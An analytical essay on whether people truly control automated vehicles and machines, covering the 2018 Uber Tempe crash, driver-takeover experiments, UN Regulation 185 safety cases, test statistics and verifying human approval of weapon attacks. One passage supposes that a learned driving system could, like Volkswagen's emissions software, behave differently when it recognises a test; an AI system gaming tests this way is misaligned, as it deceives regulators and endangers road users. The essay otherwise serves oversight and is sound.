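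Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The safety driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not signal that it had begun. If the system could not prevent a crash within its braking limits, it would not brake hard to make the impact less severe. The only alert came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

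### What the driver was doing, and what the company had removed

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. On the first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Records showed her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

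Vasquez first told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. Her lawyers later said in court that she had been looking at a work messaging app on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

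An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash. The NTSB judged that this was probably enough time to avoid her or at least reduce the force of the impact. That seems right for a driver with hands and feet ready, as Uber's procedures required. But average takeover times in experiments are around 2.7 seconds, so the margin was small.

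Uber had also removed most of the other protection. The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo feared that the two sets of radar would interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

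About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second employee in each car. It had cameras pointing at its drivers but seldom checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, such checks identified 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones, so Uber should have known that the problem went beyond one person.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to deal with automation complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The NTSB called the distraction both deliberate and "a typical effect of automation complacency". Both descriptions can be true, because Vasquez chose to look at a phone, and a company that gives people this job should expect some of them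 to do the same.

Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Polk, a prosecutor from another county, took the case because the local office had worked with the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a second employee.

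Vasquez probably could have prevented the crash, so the case is not a pure example of the moral crumple zone. But the criminal law dealt with only one of the failures the investigators found, and the others were decisions by people who were not in the car.

### Can anyone measure meaningful control?

Takeover experiments measure how quickly drivers take control, and crash investigations come too late to prevent the crash. In May 2026, a Delft group tried to measure meaningful human control more directly by comparing what drivers did with how much control and responsibility they felt. For *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 people aged 23 to 36 in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back.

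Each drive lasted a little under two minutes on a two-lane country road. The car kept to 50 km/h, and participants could steer but had no pedals. They had to overtake slower vehicles while others approached in the opposite lane. Once in every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had not detected the rider, and would have hit them if the participant had not intervened.

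After one manual drive, each participant did four drives in each of two modes, in random order:

- In shared control, the driver and the automation both turned the wheel all the time, and each could feel the other's force through it.
- In traded control, the automation steered until the driver applied more than a slight force. It then gave up the steering completely, and began to take it back once the driver had relaxed for a second.

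After each automated drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 whether they had enough control, felt that the car understood them, understood the car, worked together with it, felt responsible, felt safe and trusted the car. The simulator recorded the driver's reaction time, strongest push, steering corrections and takeovers, and how hard the driver and the automation pushed against each other. It also recorded how smooth the car's path was, how far it deviated from the car's planned route, and how close in time the car came to hitting the motorcyclist.

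Four of the eight predicted differences between the modes appeared. Under shared control, drivers reacted sooner, pushed less hard, kept a larger margin from the motorcyclist and intervened more often. The two modes did not differ detectably in conflict over the wheel, steering corrections, smoothness or deviation from the route. The comparisons of reaction times and interventions need some caution because the researchers had to define both measures differently for each mode.

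The links between behaviour and feelings were much weaker. George and colleagues tested 15 predictions, and only one held. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (a standardised slope of −0.34, p = 0.001). A second result was statistically significant but in the opposite direction to the prediction, as drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure gave higher ratings for having enough control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). The data did not support the other 13 predictions, including the prediction that people who intervene more feel more responsible.

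With 15 tests, a strict correction for chance would require a p-value below about 0.003. The result on conflict meets that threshold, but the surprising result on reaction time does not, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The sample was also small, young and academic, and the researchers present the study mainly as a demonstration of a method. But if reaction time were a good stand-in for the feeling of control, the data should still have shown some effect in the expected direction.

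### What Tesla drivers said

Real drivers have more experience and more to lose than people in a simulator. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analysed interviews with 99 people using a test version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. They searched the transcripts for passages where a driver described accelerating, braking, changing lanes or keeping in lane along with a feeling of safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted, a simple version of the tracking condition.

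Adding up their counts for the four manoeuvres gives these totals:

| What the driver felt | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers felt unsafe, the car had failed to do what they wanted. But it had also failed to do so in 13 of the 54 passages about feeling safe. Some of these drivers thought the car's decisions were better than their own. One described it moving into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be seconds later. Others felt safe because they were ready to step in. One kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly.

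The second reason is more worrying. These drivers may be right about themselves, but the interviews could not test whether they would intervene in time, and some of the drivers who crashed on Victor's test track might have said the same thing beforehand. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that felt risk can differ from real risk. The method is also somewhat circular, because the evidence of how a driver felt and of what the car had done often came from the same passage. The volunteers, recruited through social media, had chosen to test the software and were probably more enthusiastic about it than most drivers.

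### Feeling in control, acting fast and being in control

Feeling in control, acting quickly and being in control are easy to confuse because they go together in ordinary driving. When you turn the wheel, the car turns at once and you feel that you did it. With automation, the three can occur separately.

Late action can feel more powerful than early action. George and colleagues suggest that a driver who reacts late has to wrench the wheel and feels the effect, whereas an early correction is small and the driver may hardly notice making it. They also considered whether people who felt in control had become complacent and so reacted late, but doubted this because shared control produced both faster reactions and, in an exploratory comparison, a stronger feeling of control. Complacency could still explain differences between drivers using the same mode.

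Some participants felt that the simulated car understood them, even though it followed a fixed path and never adapted to anyone. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning of the steering may be enough to produce this feeling. A carmaker could therefore raise its customer survey scores by making the wheel softer, without making it any easier for drivers to avoid a motorcyclist.

People can also feel responsible for outcomes they have little control over. Participants felt highly responsible in both modes, apparently because the researchers had told them they were. A warning in a manual might have a similar effect on owners, who would then blame themselves for crashes they had little chance of preventing.

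Taking over quickly does not guarantee safety. The Xiaomi driver in Anhui took over about a second after the obstacle warning and still hit the barrier. A quick reaction can also be the wrong one, such as braking hard for a plastic bag when a lorry is close behind.

Being in control depends on what difference the person makes. One way to measure that is to stage the same failure with and without a person who can intervene:

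effect of the person = share of failures that cause harm without the person − share that cause harm with the person

If every car in Victor's experiment would have hit the object without intervention, the drivers reduced collisions from 100 to 28 per cent, an effect of 72 percentage points. In Tempe, the effect was practically zero. A full account would also subtract any harm people cause by intervening when they shouldn't. Even then, the number wouldn't establish that the control was meaningful, because it leaves out understanding and responsibility, but it would measure ability, which neither questionnaires nor timing can do alone.

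### Do training, better interfaces and shared control help?

Engineers and carmakers can fairly reply that poor performance is partly a result of poor design. Several of the experiments support them.

Practice helps people take over faster. In experiments, participants' second takeover was on average a second faster than their first, a difference of 33 metres at 120 km/h. But the second usually came soon after the first, often in the same session, while a real driver may go months without an urgent takeover. Practice also does little to help people stay attentive over long periods. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of Uber's driver training, which included exercises with motorised dummies in the road. She had also driven the Tempe route 73 times in automated mode, and may have learned more from those uneventful trips than from the training.

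People responded 1.41 seconds faster when an alert used sound or vibration than when it was only visual, although few studies made the comparison. But a system can't alert people to a failure it doesn't detect. In the Delft simulator and on Victor's test track, the car gave no warning of the hazard, and in Tempe it gave one too late.

Earlier alerts would give people more time to understand what is happening. According to one review summarised by Zhang and colleagues, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver; according to another, ten seconds is adequate. UN Regulation 157 normally allows ten seconds. A car can easily give that much warning of a motorway exit or roadworks on the map. For an unexpected obstacle, it would have to recognise the obstacle from 333 metres away at 120 km/h. The long-range radar on Uber's 2018 test car reached 180 metres, which would have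 allowed 5.4 seconds at that speed. Longer-range sensors would help, but the car would still have to identify what they detected.

Shared control has the most promising evidence for drivers who are supposed to stay involved. In the Delft experiment, participants reacted faster and had larger safety margins with shared control than with traded control. The traded control was a basic form with no audible warnings, so a better version might have narrowed the gap. Participants said they liked having continuous access to the wheel, but some disliked being pushed in a direction they hadn't chosen, and one felt less responsible when that happened. Shared control can't help a fallback user who is reading, a robotaxi passenger, or the farmer with the tablet, because none of them has their hands on the controls.

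Closer supervision can help people whose job is to monitor an automated system. When Uber resumed testing its self-driving cars in December 2018, it again put two employees in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, and installed cameras that alerted both the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB said that the second employee and the live monitoring had begun to address the problem. A company can supervise paid staff this way, but few car owners would accept a supervisor, and most households have no one available to monitor a robot mower.

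Uber also changed the car so that it depended less on the driver. The company kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on, removed the one-second delay, let the system brake hard even when that would only make a crash less severe, and cut the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. In Uber's own simulation of the Tempe crash, software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped the car in time without driver input.

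## What can an inspector prove about human control?

When a product has an autonomous feature, "a person is in control" contains three claims that need different evidence. For the driverless tractor, the claims are that the farmer's tablet has a stop command, that the command stops the tractor, and that the farmer will notice a child in the crop and send the command in time. An inspector can find the command in a minute and test it in an afternoon, but it is much harder to establish how the farmer will behave over the next ten years. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash had the same limit. It tested the car's new software but could not show whether the next safety driver would be watching the road.

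### What each kind of evidence can support

| Evidence | The control exists | It works when someone uses it | People will use it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Yes, once the inspector has compared them with the product | Indirectly, through the maker's own test results | Hardly at all |
| Track test | Yes | Yes, in the conditions tested | A little, if ordinary people take part and do not expect the failure |
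| Simulation | No | Yes, in many more conditions, if the model matches reality | A little, if real people sit in the simulator |
| Road data | Yes | Yes, including in conditions nobody planned | Better than the others, but only after the public has faced the risk |

On a test track, the person pressing the stop button is usually an engineer who knows what is about to happen. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the world federation of motoring clubs, warns that even if a vehicle is technically able to drive itself, an everyday driver may not know how to operate it safely. Researchers can test ordinary drivers with an unexpected failure, as Victor and colleagues did, but only once per driver, because the failure would no longer be a surprise.

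Engineers can vary the light, the weather and the child's position thousands of times in simulation. But if they model the farmer as always reacting after two seconds, they have assumed that the farmer will react, which is what they needed to prove.

Road data show what people do when nobody is testing them, but many lapses don't appear in the data. If the tablet wrongly shows "path clear", the farmer doesn't check, and nobody is on the footpath, the data look the same as they would after good supervision.

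### How the UN rules assess a self-driving car

UN Regulation 185 should take effect on 28 January 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It uses all four kinds of evidence. One example is the commuter who reads on the motorway until the car meets roadworks.

The assessment starts with the company. UN News (2026) reports that makers must have an audited safety management system covering the whole life of the automated driving system. A safety management system is a set of procedures and responsibilities for finding hazards, fixing them and checking that the fixes work. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley's account of the draft, independent auditors from inside and outside the company must periodically review the safety management system. An auditor might ask how the company would learn that drivers were misreading the takeover request, and who would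 have to act on that information.

The maker must also show that its simulations are credible. A June 2026 amendment, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires the maker to document what each set of simulation tools covers and identify its limitations. For example, a simulator that models dry roads well may be useless for wet ones.

The main document is the safety case, which consists of claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose the maker claims that the commuter's car will always have a capable driver at roadworks or else stop safely. This claim depends on several smaller ones: that the car detects roadworks early enough, that the commuter notices the takeover request, that the car can detect whether the commuter is ready, and that it stops safely if not. The maker might support the claim about detecting roadworks with simulations and road recordings, the one about noticing the request with an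 experiment on volunteers, and the one about stopping with track tests. The argument is the maker's reasoning for why this evidence is enough. An assessor can challenge any part of it, for example by asking whether the volunteers had been reading for half an hour or for two minutes.

Under Regulation 185, the approval authority reviews the safety case. In countries that adopt the UN's global template instead, a designated assessor may review it, according to Inside Global Tech. The assessor can then run confirmatory tests as a spot check. According to a European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor chooses scenarios based on the feature and its operational design domain, and may also draw on the maker's own safety claims. Some of these tests can be virtual.

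After the sale, makers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year, according to Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, driving outside the operational design domain and unauthorised modifications. In April 2026, as recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out that the text requires a report when a car fails to reach a safe state, but not when it reaches one in an unsafe place. A robotaxi that stops across a fire station's exit might therefore go unreported.

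Each car also needs a data recorder. Sidley explains that it must store safety-related data, protect them against manipulation, and let investigators retrieve them in a standard format. The June amendments require images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after. If the commuter's car issues a takeover request ten seconds before a collision, the images will start three seconds after the request. Investigators would need the recorder's other data to reconstruct what the commuter could have seen at that moment.

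### Why not use a simple pass-or-fail test?

A fixed test is better for some controls. UN Regulation 171 limits the force a driver needs to override assisted steering to 50 newtons, and any laboratory can measure that force and get the same result. No comparable test exists for handing over control at roadworks, because the outcome depends on the traffic, the weather, the cone layout and what the driver was doing.

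The European Union wrote in its 2022 rules on fully automated vehicles that the systems are too complex to assess by performance tests alone. The tests need to be supplemented by documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its life. NHTSA wrote in January 2025 that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards on automated driving "do not yet exist".

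Makers can also design a product to pass a known test. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million diesel cars contained software that could recognise an emissions test and behave differently during it. A learned driving system could develop a similar flaw without anyone intending it if its training data included the test course. A safety case requires the maker to explain in writing why the car will also be safe outside the test, which gives the authority a record to refer to if the explanation proves wrong.

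### The maker writes the case

The company with most to gain from approval writes the safety case that argues for it. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The danger is greatest in the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles.

The maker also helps define the standard it must meet. The UN texts require a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but don't quantify that level of safety. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of proposed guidance, makers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, and no approach is presumed better. One company might compare its car with crash statistics, and another with a computer model of an attentive driver. *Determining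 Absence of Unreasonable Risk* proposes 12 criteria for deciding whether a system is ready for release. These could make such judgements less arbitrary, but a company that applies them is still judging its own product.

Reviewers may struggle to check a safety case thoroughly. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's main trade group, told NHTSA that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth envisaged in the UN draft. The group has an interest in lighter review, but engineers without a stake have raised a similar problem. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, proposed giving regulators a shorter "safety case report" because the full case may be impractical to scrutinise. However, the maker decides what goes into the report and could reduce a weak experiment on takeovers to one reassuring sentence.

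The Alliance also noted that the draft left several questions open, including whether the independent reviewer must come from outside the company, what qualifications that person needs, and who is responsible if the reviewer approves an unsafe system. In September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no specific provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement.

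A safety case can have the right signatures and still miss a fatal hazard. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, completed in 2005, had missed the hazard that destroyed it. The people preparing the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and the independent adviser had not checked the work properly.

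Regulators can reduce the risk by running tests that the maker has not seen. Confirmatory tests could do this, but the Alliance points out that the draft template left them to each country's discretion. An assessor who takes scenarios only from the maker's claims will also tend to miss hazards that the maker overlooked, so at least some tests should draw on other sources, such as accident reports or other companies' failures.

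### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose a regulator wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that an intervention fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. If the true failure rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.9999 multiplied by itself n times. The test has to be long enough that such a run would happen by luck no more than 5 per cent of the time:

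0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

The regulator therefore needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, the failure rate is probably below 3/n after n attempts without a failure. The rule is only approximate for short tests, so the table gives exact values.

| Attempts, all successful | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
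|---|---|
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 100 | Above 3% |
| 1,000 | Above 0.3% |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% |

If one attempt fails, the regulator needs about 47,400 attempts in total to support the same conclusion. Good products will often fail a test that allows no failures. A control that is twice as reliable as required, failing once in 20,000 attempts, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 attempts without a failure.

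Testing a mechanical stop button 30,000 times is manageable, because a machine that presses it every ten seconds finishes in three and a half days. Testing that many takeovers by people is close to impossible, since it would take 15,000 hours if each attempt followed half an hour of automated driving. The regulator could not simply test 300 volunteers 100 times each, because people get faster with practice and start to expect the failure. A more realistic experiment with 100 volunteers, each tested once, could not rule out a failure rate of up to 3 per cent, even if all of them took over successfully.

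Road testing has the same problem on a larger scale. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they cause deaths no more often than American drivers do. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

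### When the person is the backup

A maker might avoid these numbers by combining a fairly reliable system with a fairly reliable person. Suppose the system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and its supervisor catches 99 per cent of errors:

1/10,000 per hour × 0.01 = 1/1,000,000 per hour

In theory, the pair lets through one error per million hours. That figure holds only if the supervisor still catches 99 per cent of errors when they occur once every 10,000 hours, which is once every five years for a supervisor who works 2,000 hours a year.

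People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools. When one image in a hundred did, they missed 30 per cent. If the supervisor also missed 30 per cent, the pair would let through an error every 33,000 hours, 30 times as often as calculated. The errors the supervisor has to catch would be far rarer than one in a hundred, so the supervisor might miss even more than 30 per cent, although a sudden swerve is easier to notice than a tool in a suitcase.

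The 99 per cent figure is also hard to check. An inspector would need to see supervisors catch 299 errors in a row to be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than 1 per cent. At one error per 10,000 hours, that would take about three million hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running ten hours a day could log those hours in ten months, but the vehicles would already be on the road before the check was complete.

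The company could plant false errors to get an answer sooner. Airports do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many of the weapons they catch. But if planting an error every hour keeps a supervisor alert, the test doesn't show how well that supervisor would catch a real error that comes once every five years without the planted ones. The result is valid only if the company keeps planting errors after approval, so the certificate should require this as part of the safeguard.

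Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the system and the person fail independently, which they often won't. For example, fog that hides a walker from the tractor's camera also hides the walker on the farmer's screen.

### What reports from the road can add

After launch, regulators can begin to collect the data that testing could not provide. To interpret it, they need to know how far the vehicles drove. Consumer Reports makes this point about crash counts, since ten crashes in a million miles is a much worse record than ten in a hundred million. It also wants each report to show whether the system had asked the user to intervene and whether a remote worker was involved. Without those two facts, a regulator could not tell whether the driving software or human control had failed.

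The Alliance, by contrast, fears that regulators will collect too much. It objects that the draft's injury threshold, "medical attention", could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't concern the details Consumer Reports wants in each report.

Near misses are more common than crashes, so they provide evidence sooner. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of near-miss indicators on recorded American driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the estimated time to collision scored 0.832.

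These indicators measure driving, not human control. A regulator interested in control could ask for the share of takeover requests that users never answered, how long the slowest one per cent of responses took, and how often the emergency brakes had to engage after a user took over. Makers could measure all of these without waiting for a crash.

### Why a certificate can go out of date

An approval applies to the product that the authority assessed, and a software update can change that product overnight. Strictly speaking, after an update that affects takeovers, the maker must repeat all 30,000 attempts unless it can show that the change could not have affected the result.

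Human control is becoming harder to prove because some newer cars use one AI model for the whole driving task, from recognising objects to deciding what to do. Japan told the UN drafting group in October 2026 that outsiders can see little of how these "end-to-end" systems decide, and that engineers have trouble reproducing their behaviour and tracing the cause of an accident. Retraining the model to handle roundabouts might also change how it behaves at roadworks, and it has no separate roadworks module for an engineer to inspect.

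The Netherlands has suggested auditing how companies manage their AI, including its data, testing and changes, so that each model update would not need re-approval. This is practical for products that change every month. But approval would then depend more on the company's procedures than on the car, and even a well-run company can release a bad update.

Routine inspections do not fill the gap. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment of vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational", and notes that periodic vehicle inspections were not designed for such complex systems. A car may also become less safe as its sensors wear, even if it never receives an update.

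Cars that kept learning after sale would be even harder to certify, because each could develop differently. According to Sandhu and colleagues, the UN framework assumes that cars will not learn this way. A maker may still collect data from its fleet, retrain the software centrally and send every car the same new version, which at least gives an inspector one version to examine.

A control that works as certified can also fail in conditions that weren't tested. Waymo's remote assistants could release a waiting car on an ordinary day, but not during the San Francisco power cut, when too many cars sent requests at once. The European Commission has since proposed that makers have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

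Vague terms make it harder to judge whether a car complies. The draft UN template required the car to check that a fallback user was "awake" and "correctly seated", and the Alliance complained that it defined neither term precisely enough. Someone with open eyes and a reclined seat might pass in one country and fail in another. The meaning of "other road user" is also open to argument. When the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition, some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

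### Must an outsider assess machines that learn?

Under the EU's machinery law, whether anyone outside the company must examine a machine-learning safety system depends on an undefined term, "self-evolving behaviour". The Machinery Regulation requires outside assessment for six categories, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023). Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts. The other two are safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

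Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the term covers software that stopped learning before it was sold, such as the tractor's system for recognising people, because its behaviour still came from training. Intertek sells assessments and would gain customers from this broad reading, but the Regulation's preamble also supports it.

The wording favours a narrower reading. The list already limits both categories to systems "using machine learning approaches", so the term "self-evolving" would be redundant if it covered everything produced by machine learning.

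Intertek estimates that the vast majority of AI systems in use have fixed parameters, so the choice between the two readings has large practical effects. Under the narrow reading, the tractor's maker could freeze the software and assess it without an outside body. That would reward makers for choosing a design that is easier to test, but it would leave most learned safety functions without an outside check. The broad reading is safer until the Commission settles the matter, because a frozen system can still fail to recognise a child lying in the crop.

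An outside assessor would check only part of the human control over the tractor. When a machine has a built-in learning system, the assessor examines only that system, and so could test the recognition software thoroughly without considering whether the farmer understands the tablet. If the software keeps learning, the assessor would also have to approve limits on what may change. For example, the tractor might be allowed to adapt its steering to soft ground but not to raise the threshold at which it stops for a person.

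### Weapons that look the same with or without human approval

A regulator can demand a carmaker's documents and test its vehicles because the carmaker needs permission to sell them, but no one has that power over an army. Arms inspectors have usually relied on counting things they can see, such as missiles and launchers, but they can't see from the outside of a weapon whether a human must approve its attacks. Two drones can have the same airframe, camera and explosive charge, and differ only in whether the software waits for an operator to confirm the target.

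Some weapons are publicly known to have both modes. The American Patriot air defence system can wait for an operator to approve each launch, or fire automatically unless the operator intervenes. Armed forces have reason to want both, because an enemy can jam the link to a remote operator or attack with more missiles than people can assess. An inspector who saw a drone wait for approval one day would not know how it was configured the next. Examining the software would help only until the next update, and few governments would allow it, since an enemy could learn from the code how to defeat the weapon.

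Even after an attack, outsiders may be unable to establish whether a human controlled the weapon. In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had been used against retreating forces in Libya in 2020 and could attack without a data link to an operator. The maker, STM, replied that the drone attacks only when an operator gives the command. Both statements could be true if the drone has different modes, and the panel's report did not establish which mode was used.

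### Records that nobody can secretly change

Inspectors cannot verify a weapon's mode in advance, so *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, 2013) proposes checking individual attacks afterwards. Countries would keep records showing that a person had controlled each attack, and protect the records with cryptographic codes.

Under such a scheme, when an operator approves an attack, the system could store the images on the screen, the operator's identity, the command and the time. It would then calculate a hash, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one character of the record. The army keeps the record secret and sends only the hash to an international body. If someone alleges two years later that a drone attacked a convoy without human approval, the army shows the record to the body's inspectors, who recalculate the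 hash and compare it with the one they received. If the two match, nobody has changed the record since the army sent the hash. Each hash can also incorporate the previous one, so that inspectors can tell if someone has removed a record from the middle of the series.

The method makes lying harder, because an army would have to fabricate a record before knowing which attacks inspectors would ask about. But a matching hash proves only that the record is unchanged, not that it was true. Software could generate a false approval and hash it like any other record. An army could also use some drones without recorders, and even an unbroken chain of records would not reveal attacks that were never recorded. Inspectors might compare the number of records with the number of drones used, but they would have to trust the army's count of drones too.

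Governments would also have to agree to open the records, which could reveal tactics and intelligence sources. If a government refused, inspectors could tell from the hash that a record existed, but not what was in it. A treaty could still be worth having without reliable inspection. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons, under the same UN convention that hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, has no inspection system.

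The technique is more promising for civilian products, because a court or regulator can compel a company to produce its records and can examine the recorder. A robotaxi company could deposit a hash of its remote assistants' recorded decisions every day. The company could not rewrite those records after a crash without detection, though they would still show only what the assistants did.

### What a log shows about understanding

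An inspector can use logs more easily to prove that a supervisor did not understand a request than to prove that they did. Suppose a supervisor of delivery robots approves 400 requests in a shift, usually within one second, but the camera picture takes two seconds to load. The inspector can prove from the log that the supervisor approved most of the requests without seeing the picture. If the supervisor had taken eight seconds each time, the inspector could not tell from the log whether they had studied the picture carefully or talked to a colleague.

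An eye tracker gives an inspector more evidence about whether a driver was in control, but not proof. In Tempe, video, phone records and the tablet's data together contradicted the driver's first account. But an eye tracker would have rated the drivers who hit the object in Victor's test-track study as attentive.

An inspector can learn more by comparing decisions across cases. The company could mix 50 planted requests in which moving the robot would be dangerous with 50 in which it would be safe. A supervisor who refuses 48 of the dangerous requests and two of the safe ones can tell them apart, while one who approves all 100 either can't or isn't trying. This test is close to the tracking condition for meaningful control, under which a decision should change when the relevant reason changes, but it is applied to the person instead of the machine. A supervisor who scores well may still be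 relying on a red warning box drawn by the software, and would then miss any danger the software missed. The planted cases should therefore include some dangerous requests with no warning box.

Asking people directly can reveal what they have understood. In a method that the engineer Mica Endsley developed for pilots in the 1980s, researchers pause a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask participants what is happening and what will happen next. A company can test paid supervisors this way during training. Traffic on a motorway can't be paused, and few car buyers would agree to take such a test. To assess commuters, an inspector will therefore have to rely on volunteers who resemble the buyers in age, experience and how much of the manual they have read.
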